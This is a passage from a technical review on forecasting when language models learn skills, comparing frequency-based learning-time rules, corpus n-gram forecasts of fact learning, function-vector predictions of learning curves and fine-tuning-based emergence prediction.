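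Frequency can also affect difficulty. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training pretrained models on documents with updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether a model acquired a new fact was how often the fact's entity had appeared in the original training. The models learned new facts about common entities briefly and then forgot them, and they learned almost nothing new about rare ones. In Minniti and colleagues' terms, earlier exposure seems to lower the conditional complexity of later facts. If so, even an experiment with perfect frequency counts could not treat frequency and difficulty as independent in ordinary text.

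### Forecasting an ability from its use frequency

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues suggested that researchers could forecast future capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help prediction in the training corpus. Such a forecast would also need a known skill to calibrate against and a rule for converting frequency into learning time.

The rule alone makes a large difference. Suppose, hypothetically, that a known skill helps on 1% of samples and emerged after 10 billion tokens, and a new skill would help on 0.01%.

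| Rule for learning time | Predicted emergence of the new skill |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/p, as in the quantization model | 1 trillion tokens |
| Proportional to p^(−0.81), as on multitask sparse parity | About 420 billion tokens |
| Proportional to rank, as in the Domino model with α = 0.4 | About 270 billion tokens |

All three forecasts also assume that the skills are equally hard to learn. If the new skill takes five times as long to learn at equal frequency, the first forecast becomes 5 trillion tokens.

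Use frequency is the hardest part to measure. Researchers can search a corpus for the names in a fact, but not for every sentence where following a long argument would help predict the next word. Gradient clustering finds the tokens on which a model already uses a skill, so it cannot count the uses of a skill that no model has. Researchers could use a larger model to label the text for a smaller one, but this would forecast the smaller model's learning only for skills the larger model already has.

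As of October 2026, nobody seems to have forecast a general ability this way. The closest attempt, by Picozzi, covers facts. Picozzi measured how strongly patterns of one, two and three words in the corpus favour the right answer over a wrong one, and used one set of facts to calibrate how this relates to learning. The same formula then predicted the learning curves of new facts in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with an R² of 0.78 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Predicted learning times were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. This is a real forecast because the corpus statistics exist before training starts. But they measure how clearly short patterns point to the answer rather than use frequency, and abilities such as arithmetic have no obvious short patterns to measure. The work is also a single preprint on small models.

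#### Forecasts from internal representations

Liu and colleagues forecast learning curves using the model's internal activations. For each task, they averaged the activations over prompts the model had answered correctly to get a "function vector". They then predicted each composite task's accuracy at each checkpoint from the other tasks' accuracy at that checkpoint, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

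Across nine models, the mean R² was between 0.68 and 0.84. This is close to Picozzi's figures, but the two are hard to compare because Liu and colleagues use the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, which ignores differences in height. A forecast that was always half the true accuracy would score 1. The average error in accuracy ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. Curves that rise during training also tend to correlate, so part of the score may come from the general upward trend. The test covers 26 composites because Liu and colleagues left out tasks whose accuracy barely changed, mainly the reversed strings.

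Using only simple tasks to make the predictions raised the average error by 13.5 points. The learning curves of composite tasks therefore seem to share something that those of their parts lack, perhaps because composites require applying one operation to the result of another. This is better evidence for a separate ability to combine skills than the order of emergence is.

However, the method cannot forecast an ability before it appears. It needs correct answers to build the function vector, so some version of the model must already do the task correctly at least occasionally. It also needs the model's accuracy on the other tasks at every checkpoint it predicts, so it can only fill in a missing curve for the part of a run that has already happened. Liu and colleagues' suggestion of using the task suite to monitor whether a model is developing ahead of or behind schedule is more realistic.

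Forecasters can also predict when a skill will emerge without analyzing the training corpus, by fine-tuning an existing model, that is, training it a little further on a specific task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) applies this method to two series of OpenLLaMA models and MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. It correctly predicted that the second series would start to improve at a higher validation loss, and so earlier, than the first. The forecast gives the overall loss at which a skill emerges and uses neither the skill's frequency nor its complexity.

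Researchers could start testing the 2023 suggestion directly with existing data. LLM360 has published the training text of Amber and Crystal, and Liu and colleagues have the emergence times of their tasks in both models. Researchers could estimate how often each simple task helps prediction in each text collection, fit the rule for learning time on half of the tasks, and use it to predict learning times for the other half. The prediction errors would show whether harder tasks are learned later than their frequency predicts.
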